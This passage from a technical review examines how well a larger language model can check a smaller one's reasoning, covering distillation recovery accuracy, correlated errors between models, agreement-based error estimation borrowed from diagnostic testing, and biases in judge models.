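They also argue that even an ideal teacher can't fully correct a student this way. Suppose the teacher favours "Wait" after the false discount, but the student has written "So". The teacher's next distribution is then conditioned on a prefix that includes "So", and it may favour "Wait" again. The teacher never scores the text that should come after "Wait", such as "15% of 80 is 12", so its scores can encourage the student to backtrack but don't show it how to continue.

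### How much accuracy the larger model loses

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, measured the effect with recovery accuracy. They kept the first part of a student's answer, let the teacher finish it and checked the final result. If the answer has $L$ tokens and they keep a fraction $r$, then $k = \lfloor rL \rfloor$ tokens remain and

$$\text{Rec}(r) = \Pr\big[\text{final answer is right} \mid \text{teacher continues from } x, y_1, \ldots, y_k\big].$$

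At $r = 0$ the teacher works alone. The table gives averages over five sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Teacher | Alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% | After 90% | Student alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.99% | 32.76% | 28.91% | 24.82% | 22.36% | 12.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.63% | 40.32% | 37.08% | 37.73% | 36.51% | 29.58% |

The Qwen teacher, Qwen3-4B, loses more than half its accuracy by the midpoint of the student's answer, and almost three quarters of its total drop in accuracy comes in the first quarter. The DeepSeek teacher loses about ten points. The Qwen teacher is stronger than its student but not larger, because the student is a base model of the same size. The DeepSeek student has 1.5 billion parameters.

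The paper acknowledges that it lacked a control condition in which the teachers continued from their own prefixes. The results therefore can't separate the effect of who wrote the prefix from the effects of its length or of how hard it is to continue. Some decline in the teacher's accuracy is also unavoidable. When only a tenth of an answer is left to write, the result depends heavily on what the student has already written, so the teacher's accuracy should move towards the student's.

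A student that continues its own partial answers has the same average accuracy wherever the continuation starts, so its accuracy is a useful baseline for the teacher. The Qwen teacher beats that baseline by 48.50 points when it works alone, but by 9.87 points when it continues from the first 90% of the student's answer.

Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, had Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B each continue from the other's text on MATH500 problems. Alone, the smaller model solved 73.8% of the problems and the larger one solved 85.8%. The larger model did worse the more of the smaller model's text it had to continue from, while the smaller model did better the more it received of the larger model's text. So whether a longer prefix raises or lowers accuracy depends on what it contains.

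### Mistakes or unfamiliar text?

The student's text could mislead the teacher because it contains mistakes or because its style is unfamiliar. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from a student, Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The researchers randomly selected 150 of each, cut every answer at seven points, and had the teacher continue 16 times from each cut and 16 times from the question alone.

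When the student's answer was right, the teacher's accuracy never fell below 93%. The student's wrong answers included 85 problems that the teacher could solve at least half the time alone. On these, the teacher's accuracy fell from 82% with no prefix to 29% at the last cut. Since the problems were within the teacher's ability, the student's mistakes probably caused most of the decline.

This doesn't show that unfamiliar text is harmless, because the student had already been trained by the same teacher for 80 updates. Its style was probably closer to the teacher's than an untrained student's would be. Unfamiliar style may help explain why Qwen3-4B lost so much accuracy in the first quarter of a base model's answers.

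Access to a correct solution doesn't prevent the decline. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was the same model as the student but also received a reference solution. Its accuracy still fell as it continued from longer parts of wrong answers, but stayed stable or rose on right ones. This suggests that more knowledge alone may not solve the problem, although the teacher was no larger than the student.

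The effect also occurs outside distillation. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) introduced distracting reasoning into solutions to 200 questions that each of the 15 tested models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model recovered in 44% of cases when the distraction came at the start, and in 62% to 67% when it came later.

### Continuing a mistake while being able to find it

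At the last cut, the teacher reached the student's wrong answer in 35% of attempts, which was half of all its failures. With no prefix, it did so in only 1% of attempts. In the jacket problem, this would mean continuing from the false discount to an answer of 69.

The teacher could still find mistakes when asked to list them without seeing the correct answer. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had the answer and judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. This share did not clearly decline on the prefixes from which the teacher rarely recovered. These figures don't measure how many of the real errors the teacher found, and Qwen3-8B could have misjudged some of the listed ones.

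The teacher's token probabilities contained much less of this information. At 132 points after an error, the researchers compared a 64-token continuation that built on the error with one that corrected it. The correction's average $A_t$ was only 0.24 per token higher. When the teacher's context included the correct answer and a list of the errors, the difference was 1.47. A checker normally can't use even the smaller difference, because it has only the smaller model's continuation and no correction to compare it with.

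### Repetition loops and mismatched tokens

Sometimes the larger model's probabilities give no sign of the smaller model's mistake. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show a student that gets stuck repeating the same text. The teacher also gives the repeated tokens high probabilities, presumably because the earlier repetitions make the next one easy to predict. Because the two models agree on each token, training does little to stop the loop. A checker based on surprisal would probably rate the loop as normal text.

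Fu and colleagues also describe false alarms caused by tokenizer mismatch, which occurs when two models' tokenizers split the same text into different tokens. In their example, both models write the word "think" in angle brackets. One splits it into the opening bracket, the word and the closing bracket, while the other splits it into the opening bracket joined to "th", then "ink", then the closing bracket. The teacher therefore gives the student's first token a low probability, even though both models would write the same characters.

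This problem is easier to avoid when checking a finished answer, because the reference model can split the text into its own tokens. Special tokens, such as the end-of-answer marker, can still cause trouble if the two models use different ones.

### Remedies and what they gained

Researchers have tried to improve the teacher's scores, or to avoid scoring text where those scores are unreliable. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* and *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies on the same student, Qwen3-1.7B, with versions of the same 4B teacher. The table gives the student's average accuracy. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, so the columns aren't comparable.

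| Method | What the teacher does | *Recovering Reliable Supervision* | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 34.07% | 22.51% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | scores the whole answer | 50.08% | 39.37% |
| Early tokens only | scores only the beginning | 52.55% | 44.54% |
| Relay | writes short stretches of the answer | 53.68% | 45.35% |
| Trajectory refinement | rewrites the whole answer | 41.42% | 28.97% |
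| Critique | lists errors before the student rewrites | 54.65% | – |
| Relay with a specially trained teacher | writes short stretches of the answer | – | 47.65% |

Each study developed the method that came first in its own comparison.

#### Scoring only early tokens

A short prefix leaves less room for mistakes, and the beginning of an answer also seems to matter most for learning. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on different parts of its answers. After 30 updates, the student scored 34.8% on AIME 2024 when trained on the first 1,024 tokens, 15.8% to 23.8% when trained on other stretches of the same length, and 40.0% when trained on whole answers. When they started with very short prefixes and gradually lengthened them, the student came close to the results of full training with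 less than half the computation.

Scoring only the beginning of a response can also do harm. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student was trained only on the first 256 to 1,024 tokens, its score on the GPQA science questions fell from 11.2% to about 1%.

Zu and colleagues scored only the first 20% of each answer and changed how they compared the distributions. Together, the two changes raised average accuracy by 1.89 to 5.29 points across three pairs of models. Scoring less of the answer helped by itself, but the new comparison helped more.

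#### Comparing several likely tokens

Standard implementations compare the two models' probabilities only for the token the student wrote. Fu and colleagues compared them for the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. Keeping the single-token comparison but ignoring mismatched special tokens raised accuracy to 40.7%, so much of the improvement may have come from avoiding false penalties.

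Both results are uncertain. Two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024 and 2025, have only 30 problems each, and seven more correct answers on them account for most of the rise to 41.7%. Comparing more tokens also leaves the student's mistake in the prefix.

#### Rewriting the answer or taking over

Trajectory refinement removes the mistake before scoring. The teacher reads the student's whole answer and writes an improved version, which the student trains on. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics average by 2.08 points over standard on-policy distillation. But it did much worse than the standard method in the two studies in the table. Jiang and colleagues used an 8B teacher and let their 1.7B student write long reasoning before answering, while the other two studies used a 4B teacher and turned that mode off. It isn't clear which difference matters.

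*Pass the Baton* (2026) introduced the relay method, in which the teacher takes over for part of the answer. In the version that Ma and colleagues describe, the teacher takes over when its most likely next token is a word of reflection, such as "Wait", and none of the student's five most likely tokens is one. The rule is based directly on the distinction between continuing a line of reasoning and correcting it.

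#### Training the teacher to recover

*Meet Students Where They Are* trained the teacher before distillation. The teacher continued student answers that had been cut off at random points, and it received a reward whenever its final answer was right. This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28.91% to 49.88% when it took over halfway through the student's answers, and from 22.36% to 47.68% when it took over 90% of the way through. The student trained by this teacher averaged 35.30%, while the one trained by the original teacher averaged 31.52%.

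However, after this training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy when working alone fell by 6.60 points, from 60.99% to 54.39%. The DeepSeek teacher's rose by 2.51 points, so the loss isn't inevitable. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B the same amount of training on whole problems, and its student then averaged only 31.97%. This suggests that recovering from another model's mistakes is partly a separate skill from solving problems. These results come from single training runs.

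Ma and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their specially trained teacher was 2.55 points more accurate at continuing student answers than a teacher trained on whole problems. The student averaged 47.37% with the specially trained teacher and 45.17% with the other over three training runs of the relay method.

### What carries over to checking answers

*Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a checker because it compares token scores with whether the finished answers were correct. Qwen3-32B scored 1,024 answers that Qwen3-8B gave to mathematics problems. Of all the tokens, 67.84% were in wrong answers but showed little divergence between the models. By Ma's figures, about 8.1% of the tokens in wrong answers showed high divergence, compared with 6.1% in right answers.

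The larger model could not solve many of these problems itself, so Ma repeated the test on problems the model had solved in all four attempts. High-divergence tokens made up about 7.3% of wrong answers and 5.5% of right ones. Counting high-divergence tokens would therefore be a poor way to find wrong answers, even on problems the larger model reliably solves on its own.

Ma's measure may understate what a better score could do. It also counts a token as divergent when the larger model gives it a much higher probability than the smaller one does, which is little evidence of an error. And it counts all divergent tokens equally, however large the difference. Shen and colleagues' score, which used only the largest disagreements in each answer, did much better on school mathematics.

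The results on recovery accuracy apply less directly to checking, because they measure what a teacher writes, whereas a checker may only need one high score at the moment of the mistake. The teacher stayed reliable on sound prefixes, and the prefix is still sound until the first mistake. This suggests that a high score at the first mistake deserves more trust than low scores after it. But the first high score may not mark a mistake, since, as *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, a teacher's probability alone can't distinguish a stylistic preference from a useful correction.

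The remedies may not carry over to checking either. A checker that reads only the beginning of an answer will miss later mistakes. Training a reference model to recover from mistakes might improve its scores, but *Meet Students Where They Are* cautions that a model that writes better continuations isn't necessarily better at locating errors. The relay method's rule for taking over could serve as a warning sign, but its success in training doesn't show how many false alarms it would produce.

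Ma suggests another way to locate a mistake, which is to have the reference continue from several points in the smaller model's answer and see where it stops reaching the right result. Without an answer key, a checker could look for the point where the continuations stop matching the answer the reference reaches alone. This takes a lot of compute, since the study of right and wrong answers needed 128 continuations by the teacher for each answer it examined. Comparing final answers takes far less, but it can't show where the reasoning went wrong.

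## What do agreement and disagreement show if both models can be wrong?

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. When they give the same answer, both may be right or both may have made the same mistake. The conclusions a checker can draw depend on how accurate each model is and how often they make the same mistakes.

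### Four possible outcomes

On any question, both models are right, only the smaller model is right, only the reference is right, or both are wrong. When both are wrong, their answers may match or differ. In the jacket problem, for example, both models could answer 69, or one could answer 69 and the other 72.25. In the table, each letter stands for the share of questions with one outcome.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
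|---|---|---|
| Smaller model right | $b$ | $s$ |
| Smaller model wrong | $r$ | $m$ (same wrong answer) + $d$ (different wrong answers) |

The models disagree on a share $s + r + d$ of the questions. Suppose a checker flags the smaller model as wrong every time this happens. The flag is correct for $r$ and $d$ and false for $s$. Its precision is the share of flags that are correct, and its recall is the share of the smaller model's wrong answers that it flags:

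$$\text{precision} = \frac{r+d}{s+r+d}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{r+d}{r+d+m}$$

The smaller model's accuracy is $b + s$ and the reference's is $b + r$, so $r - s$ equals the gap in accuracy between the two models, however their errors overlap.

### Three worked examples

Suppose the smaller model answers 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly and the reference answers 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, both models are right on 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. If each wrong option is also equally likely, two wrong answers match a third of the time, so the models give the same wrong answer on 1% of the questions ($m$) and different wrong answers on 2% ($d$).

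The table compares this with two other pairs of models. One pair keeps the same accuracies, but both models are wrong on the same 8% of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 6% of all questions. In the other, both models are 90% accurate and their errors are independent.

| | 70% and 90%, independent errors | 70% and 90%, shared errors | 90% and 90%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
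| Both right | 63% | 68% | 81% |
| Only the smaller model right | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| Only the reference right | 27% | 22% | 9% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Disagreement | 36% | 26% | 18.7% |
| Precision | 81% | 92% | 52% |
| Recall | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| Wrong answers among those that agree | 1.6% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

Shared errors reduce recall from 97% to 80%, because the checker never flags a mistake that both models make. But they raise precision from 81% to 92%, because the larger model is then rarely wrong on a question the smaller model gets right. Someone who reviewed only the flagged answers would conclude the checker had improved.

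The agreement rate is also a misleading estimate of the smaller model's accuracy. It equals $b + m$, while the accuracy is $b + s$, so it is too high whenever $m$ is larger than $s$. With shared errors, the models agree on 74% of the questions, although the smaller one is right on only 70%. With independent errors, they agree on 64%, which is lower than the smaller model's accuracy.

When the models are equally accurate, $r - s$ is zero, so a flag's precision exceeds 50% only because of the questions where both models are wrong in different ways. Shared errors lower recall, because no flag appears when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose both models are 90% accurate and both are wrong on 8% of the questions, including 6% where they give the same wrong answer. Precision is then 67%, but recall is only 40%.

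These examples use questions with four options, where two wrong answers often match by chance. Such matches are rare when the answer can be any number, as on GSM8K, so recall would be close to 100% if the models' errors were independent.

### How often real models share errors

When two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

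When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate. According to the regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate match on about 74%. Models from the same company also matched more often, but models from different companies can make the same mistakes too. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

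When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the key generally overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, as in the shared-error example. It understated the accuracy of more accurate ones, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

These matching rates cover only questions that both models get wrong. Recall also depends on how many such questions there are, which error correlation measures. If $e_s$ and $e_r$ are the two models' error rates, the correlation is

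$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_s e_r}{\sqrt{e_s(1-e_s)\,e_r(1-e_r)}}.$$

It is 0 for independent errors and 0.36 in the shared-error example.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for models that chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Pairs made up of a leading model and a small open-weight model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of only 0.07. With two options, any two wrong answers match, so these figures are enough to estimate how well a comparison would work:

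| Pair | Accuracies | Error correlation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model and small model | 89% and 66% | 0.07 | 82% | 86% |
| Two leading models | 92% and 92% | 0.56 | 50% | 40% |

A large gap in ability therefore helps, because the larger model is right more often and shares fewer of the smaller model's errors. Comparing two leading models would miss most of their errors. These estimates come from judgements about pairs of responses, so they may not hold for chains of reasoning.

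How reliable agreement is also depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested four models from different developers on the same problems. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on the GPQA science questions. The GPQA figure is imprecise because the published rates imply that all four agreed on only about 26 of the 198 questions and were wrong on about 6 of those. The majority answer was right on only 36.9% of GPQA questions, which is low for such strong models and may point to a problem in how the study read their answers.

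The shared GPQA errors came from conventions that every model followed, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one. Similarly, if several models assumed that the shop's discount also covers delivery, they would all answer the jacket problem with 72.25.

High confidence does not rule out a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got wrong. Both were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though there were only 12 of these.

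### Does it help to add more references?

Another reference adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the models already in use. For $n$ models with an average error correlation of $\rho$, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

This number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many models there are. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between models estimating unknown quantities, so thirty of them would be worth about 1.65 independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher average correlation, 0.77, for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3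 for human forecasters.

A test of Colombian law shows the effect on voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, it isn't comparable with the rates from HELM, because it is automatically 100% when only one model fails.

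A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and a majority of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, so the weaker models alone don't explain why the vote did worse than the best model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that is almost no evidence of what the models know. If 15 people guessed at random, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Manrique and colleagues, however, take the 98.4% figure to mean that the models collectively know the answers.

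### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Two models can fail on the same questions because they have similar weaknesses or because those questions are hard for every model. To compare pairs of models with different accuracies, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a similarity measure that corrects for chance agreement. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. Their observed agreement over a set of questions $Q$ is

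$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

This is the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and $k_x$ the number of options for question $x$. The agreement expected from independent models is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q}\frac{1}{k_x - 1},$$

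and the similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The similarity is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree with full confidence. If each model in the earlier examples gives its chosen answer a probability of 1, the 70% and 90% models with independent errors have observed and expected agreement of 0.64, so their similarity is 0. With shared errors, their observed agreement is 0.74, so their similarity is (0.74 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.28.

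Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they think difficulty explains little of the trend.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data and found that the result depends heavily on what counts as independent. It used a model from educational testing that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each answer option. After this adjustment, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

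However, the adjustment can hide shared errors. If every model picks the same tempting wrong option, the method counts that option as difficult and measures no excess agreement. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models looked almost uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is correct.

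The cause of shared errors doesn't change a checker's recall, but it matters when choosing a reference. If models fail together because a question is hard, a reference from another developer will probably fail too, and only a more capable one will help. If they fail together because they were trained similarly, a different kind of model may help even if it is no stronger, as Gorbett and Jana suggest. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with one another, which supports choosing a more capable reference.

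Comparing how models write may also help in choosing a reference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file compressor to measure how many patterns two models' texts share. They compared the errors of 38 models on ten benchmarks, correcting for wrong options that many models choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, matching errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose text was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. The relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but measuring text similarity needs no answer key.

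Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven questions in a test of over 12,000 on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the official answer was wrong or several options were correct. Such questions are too rare to explain the general pattern of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average shared error by only 5.3%.

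### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If the reference's error rate $e_r$ is known from earlier tests, the disagreement rate puts limits on the smaller model's error rate $e_s$. The difference between $e_s$ and the disagreement rate is $m - s$. Both $m$ and $s$ are parts of the reference's errors, so

$$|e_s - \text{disagreement}| \le e_r.$$

In the shared-error example, the models disagree on 26% of the questions and the reference is wrong on 10%, so the smaller model's error rate must be between 16% and 36%. Its true error rate is 30%. These limits hold however the errors overlap, but they are too wide to be very useful unless the reference is very accurate.

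A narrower estimate requires more assumptions. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older test that also makes mistakes. There are five unknowns: each test's false-positive rate and false-negative rate, and the share of people with the disease. Giving both tests to one population produces four combinations of results, whose shares add up to 1, so they supply only three independent numbers.

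Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using two populations with different rates of the disease. The second population adds three known numbers but only one unknown, the share of its people who have the disease, which brings the totals to six known numbers and six unknowns. The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the tests' errors are independent among people with the disease and among people without it.

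Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. In a school district, 18 people tested positive on the Mantoux test, and 4 of them tested negative on the Tine test. Treating the Mantoux test as ground truth would imply that the Tine test misses 22% of cases. Hui and Walter estimated a miss rate of 3.1%, because some of the 18 were probably false positives. An earlier study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis had found a miss rate of 3.3%.

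Language models could serve as the tests, judging whether solutions are correct, with a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones as the two populations. But the models would probably make more mistakes on the hard set, which would break the assumption that error rates are the same in both populations.

With three observers, one population is enough, as Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. A simplified version for language models shows why. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and their errors are independent. Models $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $c_{ij}$ satisfies

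$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j), \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2c_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

Three agreement rates are enough to find the three accuracies:

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}$$

If the agreement rates are $c_{12}$ = 62%, $c_{13}$ = 66% and $c_{23}$ = 74%, the right-hand side is 0.24 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.16. So $2a_1 - 1$ is 0.4 or −0.4, and the first model's accuracy is 70% or 30%. To choose 70%, we must also assume that the model does better than guessing. The other two accuracies are then 80% and 90%.

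Now suppose the second and third models share errors and are both wrong on 7% of the questions, rather than the 2% expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement rises from 74% to 84%, and nothing else changes. The formula now estimates their accuracies at 86% and 98%, and the first model's at 67%. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of the two models that share errors and underestimates that of the independent one.

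When two human observers make the same errors, a third can also look less accurate than they are. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three radiologists had read separately. The estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%. The second radiologist may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that errors shared by the other two would produce the same pattern. With three observers, the data can't distinguish these explanations because there are exactly as many unknowns as independent numbers. A fourth observer adds enough information to test whether the assumptions fit.

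Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, give a method that also works with more than two categories:

1. Estimate the probability of each possible true answer, for example from the majority opinion.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probabilities, giving more weight to more reliable observers.
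4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The categories must mean the same thing throughout, as "valid step" and "invalid step" do. Options A to D on a multiple-choice test don't qualify, because A on one question is unrelated to A on the next. The standard version also assumes that observers' errors are independent, so a mistake shared by several observers may be counted as the truth.

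Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume that two tests are independent when they have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, rejects this assumption for two antibody tests because both measure the same biological process, and adds terms for the dependence between them. Language models trained on much of the same text are more like the two antibody tests than like an X-ray and a blood test.

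### Correcting the estimate with a labelled sample

A small set of answers that people have checked can correct the agreement rate without any assumption about shared errors. Prediction-powered inference does this by measuring how far the automatic comparison is off on the checked answers and subtracting that amount from its result on all the others. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate, which in the notation used here is

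$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(\hat y_j - y_j).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the agreement rate on the unchecked answers, and $L$ is the number of checked answers. For each checked answer $j$, $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the models agree and 0 otherwise, and $y_j$ is 1 if the smaller model is right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the two models in the shared-error example agree on 74% of 10,000 unchecked answers, and people check another 200. They find 12 on which both models gave the same wrong answer and 4 on which the smaller model was right but the larger model disagreed. The agreement rate therefore overstates the smaller model's accuracy by (12 − 4)/200 = 4 percentage points, and the corrected accuracy is 70%.

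With $N$ unchecked answers, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{m + s - (m-s)^2}{L}.$$

For these numbers, the 95% margin of error is about 4.0 percentage points. The 200 checked answers alone would give a margin of 6.4 points, and people would have to check about 510 answers to get the margin down to 4.0 points without the reference.

The benefit depends on how well agreement predicts correctness. For the two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors, the same calculation gives a margin of 4.1 points, compared with 4.2 from the checked answers alone. A reference no better than the smaller model therefore saves almost no checking, though the corrected estimate is still unbiased.

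The checked answers must be a random sample from the same kind of question, since a correction measured on school arithmetic may be wrong for competition problems. There must also be enough of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics with very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15.

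The correction applies to the overall accuracy and doesn't identify which unchecked answers are wrong. But the same sample can show how reliable the flags are. In the example, the smaller model was wrong on 60 of the 200 checked answers and the comparison flagged 48 of them, so the comparison's recall is about 80%, give or take 10 points. People can measure recall only if they also check answers on which the models agree, because the 12 shared mistakes don't appear among the disagreements.

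## How does a stronger model fail when it grades reasoning?

A judge model reads a question and an answer and writes a verdict, such as "correct", a mark out of five or the number of the first wrong step. Unlike a perplexity score, a judge can ignore unusual wording, follow an unfamiliar method and solve the problem itself before deciding. In the jacket problem, a good judge would accept both "the discount is 12" and "the sale price is 85% of 80", and could explain why 15% of 80 isn't 16. But a judge can also write a wrong verdict that is just as convincing as a correct one.

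*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the use of language models as judges. Judge models and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers that six models had given to 80 questions. The study defined agreement as the chance that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen person would make the same choice. This measures whether they share preferences, but a verdict on reasoning can also be factually wrong. Even so, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most systems either treat judges' verdicts as ground truth or make only rough corrections, such as combining several verdicts.

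### A bias towards "correct"

In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models graded answers from three weaker models. Every judge overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. The excess was 1 to 7 points on GSM8K and 11 to 22 points on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

A judge that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong answer to it. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% at grading wrong answers to MMLU Pro questions that the two models had themselves answered correctly. The study also measured the correlation between solving a question and correctly grading an answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the judges' sensitivity to the answer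 they are reading, which resembles prefix failure.

Some wrong answers mislead every judge. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models from different developers mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. On 13 questions, all five judges gave full marks to an answer that human markers had given zero. One of these questions asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 counted the weight of the water but left out the pressure of the air above it, so its answer was about a seventh of the correct value, though the units and layout looked right.

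### When the judge writes its own answer key

One remedy is to have the judge solve the problem first. Lin and colleagues recorded each judge's answer to a question, then put it into the grading prompt as a reference. This works only if the judge's answer is right. If the judge also applies the shop's discount to delivery, its reference answer to the jacket problem will be 72.25, and it may mark the correct answer of 73 wrong.

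A judge that strictly followed its own answer key would only compare final answers, so it would miss errors it shared with the smaller model. If the two models' errors were independent, a judge that solves 90% of the problems would reject 10% of the smaller model's correct answers, and one that solves half of them would reject 50%.

The judges in the experiment had more freedom than this, because the prompt told them to solve the problem again and compare the results. On MMLU Pro, answer keys that the judges made themselves improved grading only for judges that answered more than about 50% of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. Self-made keys also made a model's own accuracy a better predictor of how well it graded, raising the correlation between the two by 0.35 on average.

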